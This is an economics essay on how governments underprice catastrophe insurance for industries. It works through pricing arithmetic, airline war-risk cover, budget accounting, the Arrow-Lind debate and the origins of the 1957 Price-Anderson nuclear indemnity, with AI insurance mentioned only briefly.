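# Industrial Policy and Underpriced Catastrophe Insurance: Nuclear Power, Airlines and Artificial Intelligence

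## What catastrophe coverage should cost and how it comes to be sold for less

Governments insure some industries against their worst accidents, usually where private insurers refuse the risk or charge a high price for it. The United States has protected nuclear power companies from the full cost of a reactor accident since 1957, and from 2001 to 2014 it sold its airlines broad insurance against terrorism and war. Critics of the nuclear scheme concluded that the industry paid less than the protection was worth, and federal officials concluded the same about the airlines. Some writers now want a public scheme for AI developers. Trout (2024) argues for one in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and hopes to avoid the crude pricing of the older programs.

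A government can sell insurance to an industry too cheaply for decades, while a private insurer that did so for long would go bankrupt. The government may do this knowingly because it wants something other than a balanced account, such as new power stations or airlines that keep flying. In *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 148 federal activities that move risk or losses from others to the government. Many of them charge nothing. GAO noted that when they do charge, the premiums may not cover the costs, because policy goals drive the spending. Judging how underpriced such insurance is requires some idea of what it should cost.

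### Expected loss and risk load

Take an invented firm whose plant has, each year, one chance in 500 of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to other people. No other accident is possible. The firm's expected loss is the size of the loss times its yearly probability:

$10 billion × 1/500 = $20 million a year

A real firm faces accidents of many sizes, and its expected loss is the sum of such products, one for each size.

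No private insurer would sell the cover for $20 million. The *Economic Report of the President* (2007), the annual review by White House economists, lists precise forecasts of a pool's total losses as one condition of a well-functioning insurance market. Car insurance comes close to meeting that condition, but insurance for the invented plant does not, because the insurer might owe $10 billion in the first year. The insurer must have capital ready to pay such a claim, and the investors who supply the capital expect to be paid even in years without an accident. To pay them, the insurer adds a charge called the risk load to the expected loss.

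*Federal Reinsurance for Disasters* (Torregrosa 2002), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study, illustrates how the tax on insurers' capital raises the price of catastrophe coverage. It compares two portfolios that each lose $1 million a year on average. Fire losses alternate between $0.8 million and $1.2 million, so the fire insurer needs only about $200,000 of capital. The hurricane insurer loses $100 million once in a century and needs $99 million. Both keep their capital in bonds that earn 8 percent, or 6 percent after corporate tax. Investors could earn the full 8 percent elsewhere, so policyholders have to make up the difference, which is $4,000 a year for fire and $1.98 million for hurricanes. This brings the fire premium to just over $1 million and the hurricane premium to nearly $3 million.

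By the same arithmetic, an insurer that held almost $10 billion against the hypothetical plant's risk alone would need about $200 million a year just to cover the tax cost, ten times the expected loss. In practice, insurers spread their capital over many unrelated disasters, so the same dollar backs several policies. Torregrosa put the usual risk load in private catastrophe deals at four to six times the expected loss. At the low end of that range, the hypothetical firm would have a risk load of $80 million and a full premium of $100 million a year.

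Prices today look lower, at least for more frequent disasters. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn extra interest, in effect an insurance premium, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Artemis (2026), a trade publication, reported an average yield of 5.98 percent in June 2026, excluding the return on the bonds' collateral, against an average expected loss of 2.31 percent. The ratio is about 2.6, a risk load of roughly 160 percent. A fund manager's figures for the end of July, also in Artemis, give a ratio of 2.2. But an expected loss of 2.31 percent is equivalent to a total loss about once in 43 years, and loads are higher for rarer events. The load is also hard to estimate, even from market prices. *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds* (2026) models a single bond, Golden State Re II, and puts the price of its risk at 9.2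 times the expected loss, or 4.3 times with a common shortcut for converting quoted spreads into prices.

Now suppose the government insures the invented firm and charges it $5 million a year. The fee is below the expected loss, which is underpricing in the strict sense. It is also below the expected loss plus a risk load, which is underpricing in the wide sense. (A fee of $30 million would be too low only in the wide sense.) The implicit subsidy is the yearly difference between what the cover is worth and what the firm pays, and its size depends heavily on the load:

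| Risk load, as a share of expected loss | Full premium per year | Subsidy if the firm pays $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict sense) | $20 million | $15 million |
| 100 percent, the low end in federal disaster bills of the 1990s (Torregrosa) | $40 million | $35 million |
| 160 percent, catastrophe bonds in June 2026 (Artemis) | $52 million | $47 million |
| 400 percent, the low end for private deals in 2002 (Torregrosa) | $100 million | $95 million |

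Economists disagree about whether a government should charge the load. A government pays no corporate tax and keeps no idle capital, so the cost in Torregrosa's hurricane example does not arise. He also points out that investors can diversify away disasters that have little to do with the stock market. CBO's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) argues the other side. It reasons that borrowers default mostly in hard times, when losses hurt taxpayers most, and that an average of good and bad years misses this. For hypothetical projects of low to moderate risk, the official budget method put the cost of a guarantee at 1 to 6 percent of the loan. The fair-value method, which approximates what a private guarantor would charge, put it at 9 to 21 percent. CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* extends the reasoning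 to federal risk-taking in general. It applies only partly to catastrophe insurance, because loan defaults cluster in recessions, while a reactor accident can happen in any year.

Any seller has reason to charge a load because its estimate of the expected loss may be badly wrong. Torregrosa cites researchers who fitted four different probability curves to the sparse record of American disasters and priced the same layer of losses, from $25 billion to $50 billion, at anywhere from $177 million to $4.6 billion a year. He doubted that a load of 100 or 200 percent would protect taxpayers against errors that large. He also expected property owners and insurers to press for low prices, and a government that cannot say what the right price is will find that pressure hard to resist.

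### Who bears which part of the loss

One party rarely bears all of a $10 billion risk. The firm keeps the first part of any loss, its retention, and private insurers take the next part. A backstop is a government's promise to pay any losses above that. If the firm and its insurers bore the first $1 billion of the invented accident, the expected cost of the backstop would fall only from $20 million to $18 million a year. The retention matters more for its effect on the firm's conduct. "First-dollar" cover, which has no retention, leaves the firm with nothing to lose from a small accident, and people tend to take less care when someone else pays, which economists call moral hazard.

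An indemnity is a promise to pay the damages that another party owes to those it has harmed. A liability cap is a legal limit on what a firm must pay its victims. The two are worth about the same to the firm. If the law caps the invented firm's liability at $1 billion, the firm has a 1 in 500 chance each year of escaping $9 billion of damages. Its expected gain is $18 million a year, the same as from free insurance for the top $9 billion. Victims are much better off with an indemnity, because they can collect from the treasury. Under a bare cap, they can collect nothing above the limit unless the legislature votes them the money.

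### Four ways of charging too little

The simplest way to underprice catastrophe coverage is to cap liability without charging a premium. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law of 1957, the American nuclear industry owes at most about $16.3 billion for an accident at one large reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide on any compensation beyond that, and the act names no source for the funds. The Fukushima accident of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, by press accounts; the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Owners of large reactors pay almost nothing for the cap. Under *§ 140.7 Fees*, a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the yearly fee depends on the gap between the legal limit and the coverage an owner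 must hold. For large reactors the two amounts are the same, so the owner seems to owe only a minimum fee, ordinarily $100 a year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap "helped encourage private investment in commercial nuclear power."

A government can instead charge a fee by a formula unrelated to risk. The nuclear indemnity fee of 1957 was $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, and the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* still sets that rate. Trout objects that such a fee cannot have encouraged operators to take more care, except in choosing the size of their reactors. The formula need not set the fee too low, but a high fee would overcharge safe plants and undercharge dangerous ones. If the cover were voluntary, the safe plants would then leave, a problem called adverse selection. CBO analysts saw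 a version of it in nuclear loan guarantees, where the Department of Energy assumed the same recovery rate after default for every project.

Legislators can also start from a market price and cap or freeze it. In 2002, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from charging an airline more than twice its June 2002 premium for third-party war-risk cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*. (War-risk insurance covers war, terrorism, hijacking and sabotage, which ordinary aviation policies exclude.) The cap applied alongside an older provision of the U.S. Code that required premiums to reflect the risk "to the extent practical." If expected losses grow, freezing a fair premium creates a subsidy that no one voted for. If the damage from the invented accident grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach about $18 billion after twenty years,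 and the expected loss would reach $36 million. A premium frozen at the original $20 million would then carry a strict subsidy of $16 million a year.

In the remaining method, the state leaves the price alone and pays part of it. GAO's *Aviation Assistance* reports that after the attacks of September 2001, the FAA used insurers' invoices to calculate the increase in each airline's war-risk premiums and reimbursed the airline for it. Chinese authorities support some insurance of new technology in a similar way. In the hypothetical example, a private insurer would charge $100 million a year, of which the firm would pay $5 million and the state $95 million. The firm gains as much as it would from a public policy underpriced by $95 million. But the state spends the money immediately, where budget officials can see it, and the insurer still has its own capital at stake, so it has a reason to inspect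 the plant.

### Missing cover and cheap cover

A government can supply insurance that nobody else sells without selling it below cost. After September 2001, insurers canceled the airlines' third-party war-risk cover. Airlines generally cannot fly without war-risk insurance because their lenders and lessors require it. A government that steps in at such a moment replaces the missing supply, and it can charge full price. If no group of private insurers could provide $10 billion of cover for the invented firm, the government could sell the firm all of it for $100 million a year. The firm might benefit greatly, but it would receive no subsidy in either sense.

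Federal practice has sometimes come close to this. In 1997, GAO officials testified that airlines paid premiums in line with the risks for the FAA's coverage of commercial flights. Torregrosa describes natural-disaster bills under which the government would have auctioned reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, at market prices meant to cover its costs. He also describes the terrorism bills that followed the 2001 attacks, which would have charged no premium in advance. CBO estimated that under the House version, the government would need about $3 billion a year to compensate taxpayers fully for the risk. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in late 2002, also has no upfront premium, though the Treasury can recover its costs after an attack through a charge on commercial policies.

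Filling a gap in the market is hard to distinguish from underpricing because cover seldom disappears altogether. More often its price jumps. In January 1991, days before the Gulf War, the war-risk premium for a flight to or from Israel rose from $6,000 to $125,000, and Trans World Airlines and Pan Am stopped flying there, although insurance was still available. After the hijackings of September 1970, the government offered airlines cover on Middle East routes at 20 cents per $100 insured. That was twice the earlier commercial rate but, according to the Congressional Research Service, well below what private insurers would probably have charged by then. The government was filling a gap and, at least in the wide sense, underpricing the cover.

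The FAA's current rules still have a milder form of the same problem. When an insurer cancels an airline's war-risk liability policy, the FAA may replace it for up to 90 days at a prorated share of the old premium, which was set before whatever alarmed the insurer.

### What a record of few claims can show

Between 2001 and mid-2014, the FAA's airline program paid just over $10 million in claims, and its fund grew to about $2.2 billion. On those figures, the airlines seem to have paid far too much for coverage.

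The invented firm shows why the inference fails. With a yearly accident risk of 1 in 500, its chance of going fifty years without an accident is (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 90 percent. In that case the government collects $250 million in fees and pays nothing, though the expected cost of the cover was $1 billion. In the other 10 percent or so of cases, the government owes $10 billion or more.

Years without an accident are weak evidence about the odds. A fee of $5 million would equal the expected loss if the accident came once in 2,000 years. At that rate, the chance of fifty years without an accident is 97.5 percent, against 90.5 percent at 1 in 500. Fifty such years therefore favor the safer estimate by a factor of only 1.08. Ruling out the 1-in-500 rate at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance would take about 1,500 accident-free years. Insuring more regions helps less than one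 might hope. Torregrosa considered six regions, each insured for ten years against a loss that comes once a century, and put the chance of at least one such loss at 45 percent. That program would therefore be more likely than not to finish its ten years without such a loss.

The 2001 attacks caused about $5.6 billion of aviation losses, adjusted for inflation, and the FAA collected $163 million in airline insurance premiums in fiscal year 2013. At that rate, premiums would cover roughly one such loss every 34 years, with nothing left for a risk load. Whether the price was too low in the strict sense depends on how often attacks on that scale should be expected, and a dozen years without one is too short a period to tell. FAA officials believed that the cap had kept premiums below what the risk required.

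Federal flood insurance shows how much one year can change a claims record. Claims from 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, exceeded the total for all the program's previous years, and the program borrowed about $17 billion from the Treasury, according to CBO's *The National Flood Insurance Program*. Claims through 2004 were therefore a poor guide to whether its prices were high enough. CBO analysts later questioned even the rates that program officials considered sufficient to cover expected claims. But a single disaster can also make an adequate price look too low. If the government charged the invented firm the full $100 million a year and the accident came in the fiftieth year, the government would have collected $5 billion and would owe $10 billion, even though the price was right.

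## Why governments support industries through cheap insurance instead of grants

Insurance sold below cost helps a company in the same way as a grant, but often under laws whose drafters intended no help at all. GAO's *Budgeting for Federal Insurance Programs* (1997) reviewed thirteen programs and found clear congressional intent to provide a subsidy in only four: crop insurance, flood insurance and two kinds of life insurance for disabled veterans. It found no clear intent in the programs closest to industrial policy, which insured airlines and merchant ships against war, American investors against political upheaval abroad, and vaccine makers against injury claims. It added that a program priced below its long-run cost subsidizes its customers whatever Congress intended.

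Congress had reasons for wanting these industries to have cover. Whether the same reasons support a low price depends on the motive.

### What each motive justifies

The nuclear indemnity of 1957 was meant to draw private firms into a field that was new to them. The usual economic case for helping such firms is that their competitors benefit from what they learn. The first company to build a new type of plant finds out which designs fail and trains engineers who later work elsewhere, and it cannot charge its competitors for most of this. In a 1962 model by the economist Kenneth Arrow, firms invest too little because part of what they learn benefits others. If other firms gain $15 million a year from the previous section's hypothetical plant, there seems to be a good case for a $15 million subsidy. The plant receives that amount when it pays $5 million for cover with an expected cost of $20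 million.

But an insurance subsidy is larger for a more dangerous plant, even if other firms learn no more from it. Suppose two more firms build plants that teach their rivals equally. One has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a $10 billion accident and the other a chance of 1 in 250, so their expected yearly losses are $10 million and $40 million. If each pays a $5 million premium, the safer plant receives a subsidy of $5 million and the more dangerous one $35 million. A grant of $15 million for each early plant would treat them alike, and the government could end it once later builders had little left to learn. The learning argument therefore supports a subsidy, but not paying it through low premiums. It is a better argument for the government offering insurance at all, since private insurers have no claims record for a new technology and may refuse to quote any price.

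Governments also step in to keep existing producers in business. In the 1980s American vaccine makers had great difficulty buying liability insurance, and Congress feared for the supply of childhood vaccines. A 1986 law set up a federal program that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault, which gave manufacturers protection they had struggled to buy. An excise tax on the manufacturers funds the program, so they or their customers bear the cost.

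The case for a low price also assumes either that frightened insurers are overcharging or that a shutdown would hurt many people besides the firm's owners. If insurers have panicked, the government can charge its own estimate of the expected loss until they calm down. If the danger really has grown, a low premium keeps planes on routes whose passengers would not pay the full cost of flying there. The federal war-risk programs do not distinguish between the two cases. Officials may offer cover when commercial insurance is unavailable "on reasonable terms and conditions," and they must judge when a high price is unreasonable.

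The military motive is different because the government is the customer. Commercial war-risk policies on ships end automatically if war breaks out among any of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, which is when the Navy would most need merchant vessels. The Maritime Administration therefore keeps a standby policy that covers eligible ships for 30 days. More than 99 percent of the aircraft war-risk insurance that the FAA had issued by 1997 was free apart from a one-time registration fee. It covered flights for the Defense Department, including most of some 5,000 flights into the Middle East in 1990 and 1991, and the department had agreed to reimburse the FAA for any claims. Charging no premium makes sense because the government creates the risk by sending the plane, and a charter airline that had to buy its own cover would add the cost to its bill.

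That reasoning does not extend to the same airline's commercial flights. A government that wants civilian aircraft on call in peacetime could pay a yearly retainer for each suitable aircraft. Cheap insurance for the whole fleet would instead subsidize airlines according to their exposure to attack.

Of the motives for cheap insurance, matching foreign support bears most directly on price. According to *Hummel on Moss* (Hummel 2013), Massachusetts did something similar in 1830, when it gave shareholders of manufacturing companies limited liability because it worried that capital would leave for other states. If a rival government sells its firms cover worth $20 million a year for $5 million, a domestic firm that pays the full price is $15 million a year worse off, and only help of about that size closes the gap. A tax credit would close it equally well, however. The rival can also cut its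 price again, and this can continue until both governments give the cover away. Neither industry then has an advantage, and both treasuries carry the losses.

### Whether the state bears risk more cheaply

A government might also charge less than a private insurer because risk costs it less. Arrow and Lind (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, a paper first published in 1970, made the best-known argument for this. When a government spreads a loss over all its taxpayers, each of them bears so little that the risk hardly matters to anyone. The total matters even less than one might expect, because a person's dislike of a gamble shrinks faster than the gamble does. If V is the variance of the whole loss (a measure of how far it can stray from its average), n the number of taxpayers and A the strength of their aversion to risk, then each bears a variance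 of V/n², and approximately:

total cost of risk = n × ½ × A × V/n² = A × V / 2n

The cost of the risk falls toward zero as n, the number of people sharing it, grows. The invented plant has a 1 in 500 chance of a $10 billion loss each year. Suppose the people sharing that risk live on $50,000 a year and are moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which makes A equal to 0.00004). The risk costs them roughly $4 million a year in total if one million people share it, and about $40,000 if 100 million do, on top of the expected loss of $20 million. The private risk load for the same plant was $80 million. Arrow and Lind attribute the result to this spreading and not to the government's ability to pool many projects, in a passage quoted by Gardner (1979) in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*.

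Foldes and Rees objected in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) that the proof depends on conditions that governments seldom meet. A project's returns must be independent of taxpayers' other income, which is unrealistic for basic industries that rise and fall with the economy. Insurance against reactor accidents fits this condition fairly well, because an accident may happen in any year, whatever the state of the economy. But a war that sinks insured ships would probably also cut trade and raise taxes, so war-risk cover fits the condition badly.

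Each person's share of the gains and losses must also be negligible. Arrow and Lind met this condition by assuming that the government taxes away every benefit and compensates every loss. An accident at the hypothetical plant would fall heavily on the people who live nearby. If they received too little compensation for their illnesses or abandoned homes, they would bear a large risk that had not been spread across taxpayers.

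Foldes and Rees's own contribution concerns taxes. A government that gains or loses money on a project must adjust its tax rates or its spending, and both affect people's incomes. To keep the project's returns independent of those incomes, Foldes and Rees had to assume, some unappealing special cases aside, that the returns are tax-free and that none of them finance public spending. They judged that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. Outside those circumstances, it can overstate or understate a project's value. They noted that the tax system may make a project pay off when incomes are low, in which case the theorem understates its value.

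The dispute matters less for pricing than it may seem. If every condition held, the government could drop the risk load and charge the hypothetical firm $20 million a year instead of $100 million. The theorem doesn't justify charging $5 million, because taxpayers would still pay the expected loss of $20 million a year, however many of them share it.

Public insurance also has a broader defense in economic history. In *When All Else Fails*, Moss (2002) treats limited liability, deposit insurance, Social Security and disaster relief as parts of one government function, managing risk. In *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government* (2008), a published lecture, Moss gives several reasons why private markets handle some risks badly: customers may know more about their risks than insurers do, people underestimate their own dangers, and any private insurer can go bankrupt before it pays. Bankruptcy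 is a serious concern in catastrophe insurance because one claim can exceed an insurer's capital.

Moss also answers the oldest objection to such programs, moral hazard. Critics raised it against limited liability in the early nineteenth century and against deposit insurance in 1933. He argues that both worked because someone monitored the companies and banks. Under limited liability, creditors bear the losses that shareholders escape, so they examine companies closely before and after lending to them. Deposit insurance removed depositors' reason to monitor their banks, and Congress created federal bank supervision in the same law. When the government loosened the rules for savings and loan associations in the 1980s while raising their insurance coverage, many of them made risky investments with insured deposits.

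Moss's condition is hard to meet with a cap on accident liability. A bank can refuse a reckless company a loan or charge it more. The neighbors of a dangerous plant have no such leverage, so a regulator or an insurer with money at stake has to monitor the plant for them.

Moss's account also helps explain why insurance is politically appealing. He thinks Americans, who distrust large bureaucracies, accept public risk management partly because it is "almost invisible." He considers this invisibility a strength, but specialists in public budgets tend to consider it a defect.

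### How the budget records a promise

In 1997, all thirteen programs that GAO reviewed used cash accounting, which recorded premiums as income when the money arrived and claims as spending when the government paid them. In GAO's example, a policy with a $1 million premium and $3 million of expected losses enters the budget as $1 million of income.

If the possible damage from the invented plant grows to $12.5 billion while its fee stays at $5 million, the expected loss is $25 million a year and the strict subsidy is $20 million. Officials record no cost when they issue the policy, because no money has left the treasury. They record the firm's fee as $5 million of income, which reduces that year's deficit. After ten years without an accident, officials have recorded $50 million of income from a program that has given away $200 million of cover. If an accident happens in the eleventh year,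 $12.5 billion of spending appears at once, too late to raise the fee or demand a safer plant.

Here is how the same year would look under other methods:

| Form of help | Budget entry in a year without an accident |
|---|---|
| Grant of $20 million, without insurance | $20 million of spending |
| Insurance for a $5 million fee, cash accounting | $5 million of income |
| The same insurance, with the expected loss recorded in advance | $20 million of cost |
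| The same insurance at fair value, with a risk load of 160 to 400 percent | $60 million to $120 million of cost |

Federal lending once had the same problem. Under cash accounting, officials recorded a direct loan as though nobody would repay it and a loan guarantee as though nobody would default, so guarantees looked free. Since the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, agencies have had to estimate the lifetime cost of each loan or guarantee when they commit to it. They add up the expected defaults and interest subsidies, subtract the payments they expect to receive, and discount the result at the interest rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity. If the government guaranteed the invented firm's debt, the expected loss would therefore enter the budget in the first year. At least under the rules of 1997, a legislator who wanted to help the firm without adding to recorded spending would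 have preferred insurance to a loan guarantee.

The 1990 method still leaves out any charge for risk. Fair-value estimates include one, which is why CBO's fair-value figures for nuclear loan guarantees were so far above the official ones.

In 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration proposed extending the budget rules for loans to insurance, beginning with bank deposits and pensions. GAO and CBO favored the idea in principle but doubted that agencies could yet estimate the costs. The proposal also let the administration count future savings from pension and deposit-insurance reforms immediately to offset tax cuts, and most observers dismissed it as a gimmick. Congress took no action. In 1997 GAO asked only that the Office of Management and Budget develop the estimates and publish them beside the cash figures. The office's staff agreed in principle but said they lacked the expertise. *Budgeting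 for Federal Insurance Programs* (Irving 1998), GAO's testimony to a House task force, still described the change as "clearly worth exploring."

The cost of this insurance is hard to estimate, especially for programs that serve strategic industries. FAA officials told GAO that no formula could set war-risk premiums, because each conflict was different, and that they could not reliably estimate expected losses for the budget. Maritime Administration officials agreed. GAO replied that an estimate need not be exact to improve on the existing figures. That seems right, since entering no cost amounts to an estimate of zero, which is usually less accurate.

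### Objections to cheap insurance and the reply

The federal pension insurer shows how cash accounting can hide a loss for years. The budget recorded cash income from the program every year from 1981 to 1992, rising from $29 million to $654 million. Over the same years, the accumulated deficit in the insurer's financial statements grew from about $190 million to $2.4 billion. Its finances then recovered, which the cash figures also did not reflect.

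Deposit insurance was a costlier case. Closing an insolvent savings institution meant recording the loss, so officials had a reason to keep it open while the loss grew. More than 1,600 banks and nearly 1,300 savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the direct cost to taxpayers was $125 billion. GAO said that recognizing the losses earlier might have prompted earlier action, but it did not claim that better accounting would have prevented the crisis.

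Cheap insurance also avoids the yearly vote that a grant usually needs. In the 1990s about 38 percent of federal flood policies were subsidized without an annual appropriation from Congress. The hypothetical government could charge its firm the full $25 million and return $20 million as a grant. The treasury would still be $5 million ahead in cash, but somebody would have to defend the grant as a line of spending. With underpriced insurance, legislators may face no vote until after a disaster. The FAA's insurance fund held about $67 million in 1997, when a single Boeing 747-400 could cost more than $100 million. After a crash, the agency would have had to ask Congress for the rest, and a refusal would have left the airline unpaid.

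A low premium goes to every insured firm, including those that would have built their plants anyway. Suppose ten firms each receive a subsidy of $20 million a year through their premiums, and eight of them would have gone ahead at full price. The government then spends $200 million a year for two extra plants, or $100 million a year for each. Grants can waste money in the same way, but officials who must choose among applicants at least have a chance to ask which ones need the help.

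Defenders of public guarantees reply that a guarantee the government rarely has to pay out on can be the cheapest way to attract investment. For the invented plant, an insurer with a risk load of 160 to 400 percent would charge between $65 million and $125 million a year to cover the $12.5 billion accident. If that price stops the project, a government that wanted the plant could pay a large part of the premium every year, or it could provide the cover itself at an expected cost of $25 million a year. To the extent that Arrow and Lind are right about spreading risk, providing the cover is up to $100 million a year cheaper. But the firm gets that saving even if it pays the government a fee equal to the full expected loss. Cutting the fee from $25 million to $5 million adds a transfer from taxpayers, which needs a separate justification, such as lessons for other firms worth at least $20 million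 a year.

Some guarantees also make the insured loss less likely. According to Moss, bank runs largely disappeared after 1933 because depositors who trust deposit insurance have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Insuring a reactor's owner does not by itself make the reactor safer, so the comparison supports a catastrophe program only if the insurance comes with inspections.

The best example for defenders of government insurance is the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a federal agency that insured American investments in developing countries against expropriation, political violence and currency controls. It filled a gap in the private market, and its premiums covered its claims. From 1971 to September 1996 it collected $922.5 million in premiums and paid $288.8 million in cash claims, nearly all of which it recovered. It settled about $227 million of further claims without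 cash. Investors normally kept at least a tenth of the risk. These figures don't show how many investments would have gone ahead without the insurance, and twenty-five years may be too short to include the worst losses.

Moss's proposal for disasters and terrorism would leave pricing to private insurers. They could pass up to 80 percent of their risk to a federal reinsurer if they passed on the same share of the premiums. If an insurer charged the invented firm $125 million, the government would receive $100 million for bearing $20 million of expected losses. The insurer would keep a fifth of the risk, so it would have no reason to underprice the policy. In a $12.5 billion accident it would have to cover $2.5 billion, and the scheme works only if some insurer will accept that risk.

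## Nuclear power in 1957: public indemnity to bring private firms in

From 1946 to 1954 no private company in the United States could own a nuclear reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved reactors and their fuel for the government and created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run the program. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, trace the monopoly to the wartime bomb project and to anxiety about international politics as the Cold War began. They find it ironic that its champions included some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government throughout their careers. The AEC postponed major work on civilian power until the weapons program was secure.

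Private firms ran nuclear plants for the government under contract, and the government bore much of the risk. *Legislative History Of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors, dates the practice to the early 1940s. Contractors could not buy ordinary insurance against nuclear hazards, so the Army often promised to cover their losses. Most of these promises depended on funds being available when a claim arrived.

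The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 let companies build, own and operate reactors under an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) license. A utility that owned a reactor would be liable for an accident like the owner of any other plant, with no government contract to protect it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1978 opinion that the profits had soon looked uncertain and the risks substantial.

### What the companies asked for

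In March 1956 Representative Melvin Price proposed that the AEC pay any uninsured claim against a reactor's owner, designer or builder, with no ceiling. Six days later Representative Sterling Cole instead proposed a liability cap alone, under which the owner and all its contractors together would owe at most twice the original cost of the plant. If a $50 million plant had done $1 billion of damage, victims could have claimed only a tenth of their losses under Cole's cap. He dropped the formula in May and introduced a bill, drafted by the AEC, to indemnify license holders.

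The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both chambers, held hearings that May and June. Utilities and manufacturers of reactor parts expressed what Burger called a "categorical unwillingness" to take part in nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability. Manufacturers had particular reason to worry, because a company that sold a valve or a pump for a modest sum could face claims for the whole accident, and a large manufacturer had more assets to lose than a small utility. Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, objected that the indemnities his company already had for naval reactor work depended on available funds, lapsed when the work ended, and did not cover its suppliers.

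Insurers also had an interest in the outcome. Ambrose Kelly, the lawyer for a group of factory insurers, suggested that private owners carry insurance "adequate for all normal losses within the capacity available from private sources," with the government covering losses above that level. This arrangement would give insurers a new line of business and spare them the losses they feared most.

Private insurers could cover about $60 million for one accident, the difference between the original total limit of $560 million and the federal share of $500 million. The joint committee approved a bill in June 1956, but Congress adjourned before either chamber debated it. The sponsors tried again in January 1957, and the act became law on September 2.

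### The accident study

In the same year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate of how bad an accident could be. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, roughly three times its electrical output, at a typical site. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the consequences if the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. As many as 3,400 people would die, and property damage would reach $7 billion. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 43,000 injuries.

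The AEC had little more than opinion on which to base the probability of such an accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts it polled put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC called this "exceedingly low" and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

The damage estimate was more than twelve times the $560 million that victims could collect under the act, so an accident of that size would have left 92 percent of the property damage unpaid. Congress's own atomic agency had already described such an accident when Congress set the limit that year. In 1964 the joint committee asked for an update, apparently hoping for better news, but the new estimates were worse because the reactors then on order were larger and held more radioactive material. The 1965 version put the worst case at 45,000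 deaths and $17 billion of property damage. Congress did not raise the $560 million limit, even when it extended the act in 1975.

A company that believed the AEC's odds would have expected to lose only $7,000 a year from the 1957 worst case ($7 billion divided by a million). Companies that refused to bear this risk may have distrusted the odds, or their managers may have been unwilling to accept any chance, however small, of losing the whole company. The second motive is an ordinary reason to buy insurance, whether or not the premium is low.

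### The terms of the act

With *Public Law 85-256* (1957), the U.S. Congress combined Price's indemnity with a liability limit. The owner of a reactor able to generate at least 100,000 kilowatts of electricity had to carry as much private insurance as was available. For smaller reactors, the AEC could accept less after considering the price of insurance and the reactor's size and location. The AEC would pay up to $500 million of claims above the private insurance, including the cost of investigating and defending them. Neither the owner nor anyone else owed more than the private insurance and the AEC's $500 million combined. A federal court could enforce this limit by halting payments, and could set money aside for illnesses that appeared years later.

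The indemnity protected the license holder and "any other person who may be liable," which addressed the manufacturers' concern about their suppliers. It excluded damage from acts of war and damage to the plant itself. It applied to licenses issued before August 1967, so Congress had to decide within ten years whether to continue it for new plants.

Federal agencies normally cannot commit money before Congress appropriates it, but one clause addressed Weaver's complaint about funds by letting the AEC sign indemnity agreements without an appropriation. This gave the companies a firmer promise, which legislators could make without voting any money.

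In exchange, Congress wrote into law an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had to review every application for a power reactor and report on it publicly except where secrecy rules applied. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application. These requirements partly met Moss's condition that someone must watch the insured firms. But the AEC, which made the final decision, also had a legal duty to encourage private nuclear power.

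### What the fee was worth

Commercial licenses, known as section 103 licenses, carried the full fee of $30 per thousand thermal kilowatts, which the AEC could not adjust for hazard. For section 104 licenses, which covered medical, research and developmental reactors, the AEC could charge less, though never below $100 a year. It had to consider the hazard when setting these lower fees.

A commercial reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts would have cost its owner $90,000 a year. If the only possible claim were one for the full $500 million, the fee would equal the expected loss when the yearly probability p satisfies:

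$500 million × p = $90,000, so p = 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,556

If a full loss was more likely than that, the government was undercharging in the strict sense. With a risk load added, the fee would be too low at even smaller probabilities. The table applies the loads from the first section to this reactor and to one of the size assumed in WASH-740.

| Reactor size and yearly fee | Break-even, no risk load | Break-even, 160 percent load | Break-even, 400 percent load |
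|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thermal megawatts, $15,000 | 1 in 33,333 years | 1 in 86,667 years | 1 in 166,667 years |
| 3,000 thermal megawatts, $90,000 | 1 in 5,556 years | 1 in 14,444 years | 1 in 27,778 years |

If a small reactor and a large one are equally likely to cause a full loss, the small one gets the better deal, because it pays a lower fee for the same $500 million of cover.

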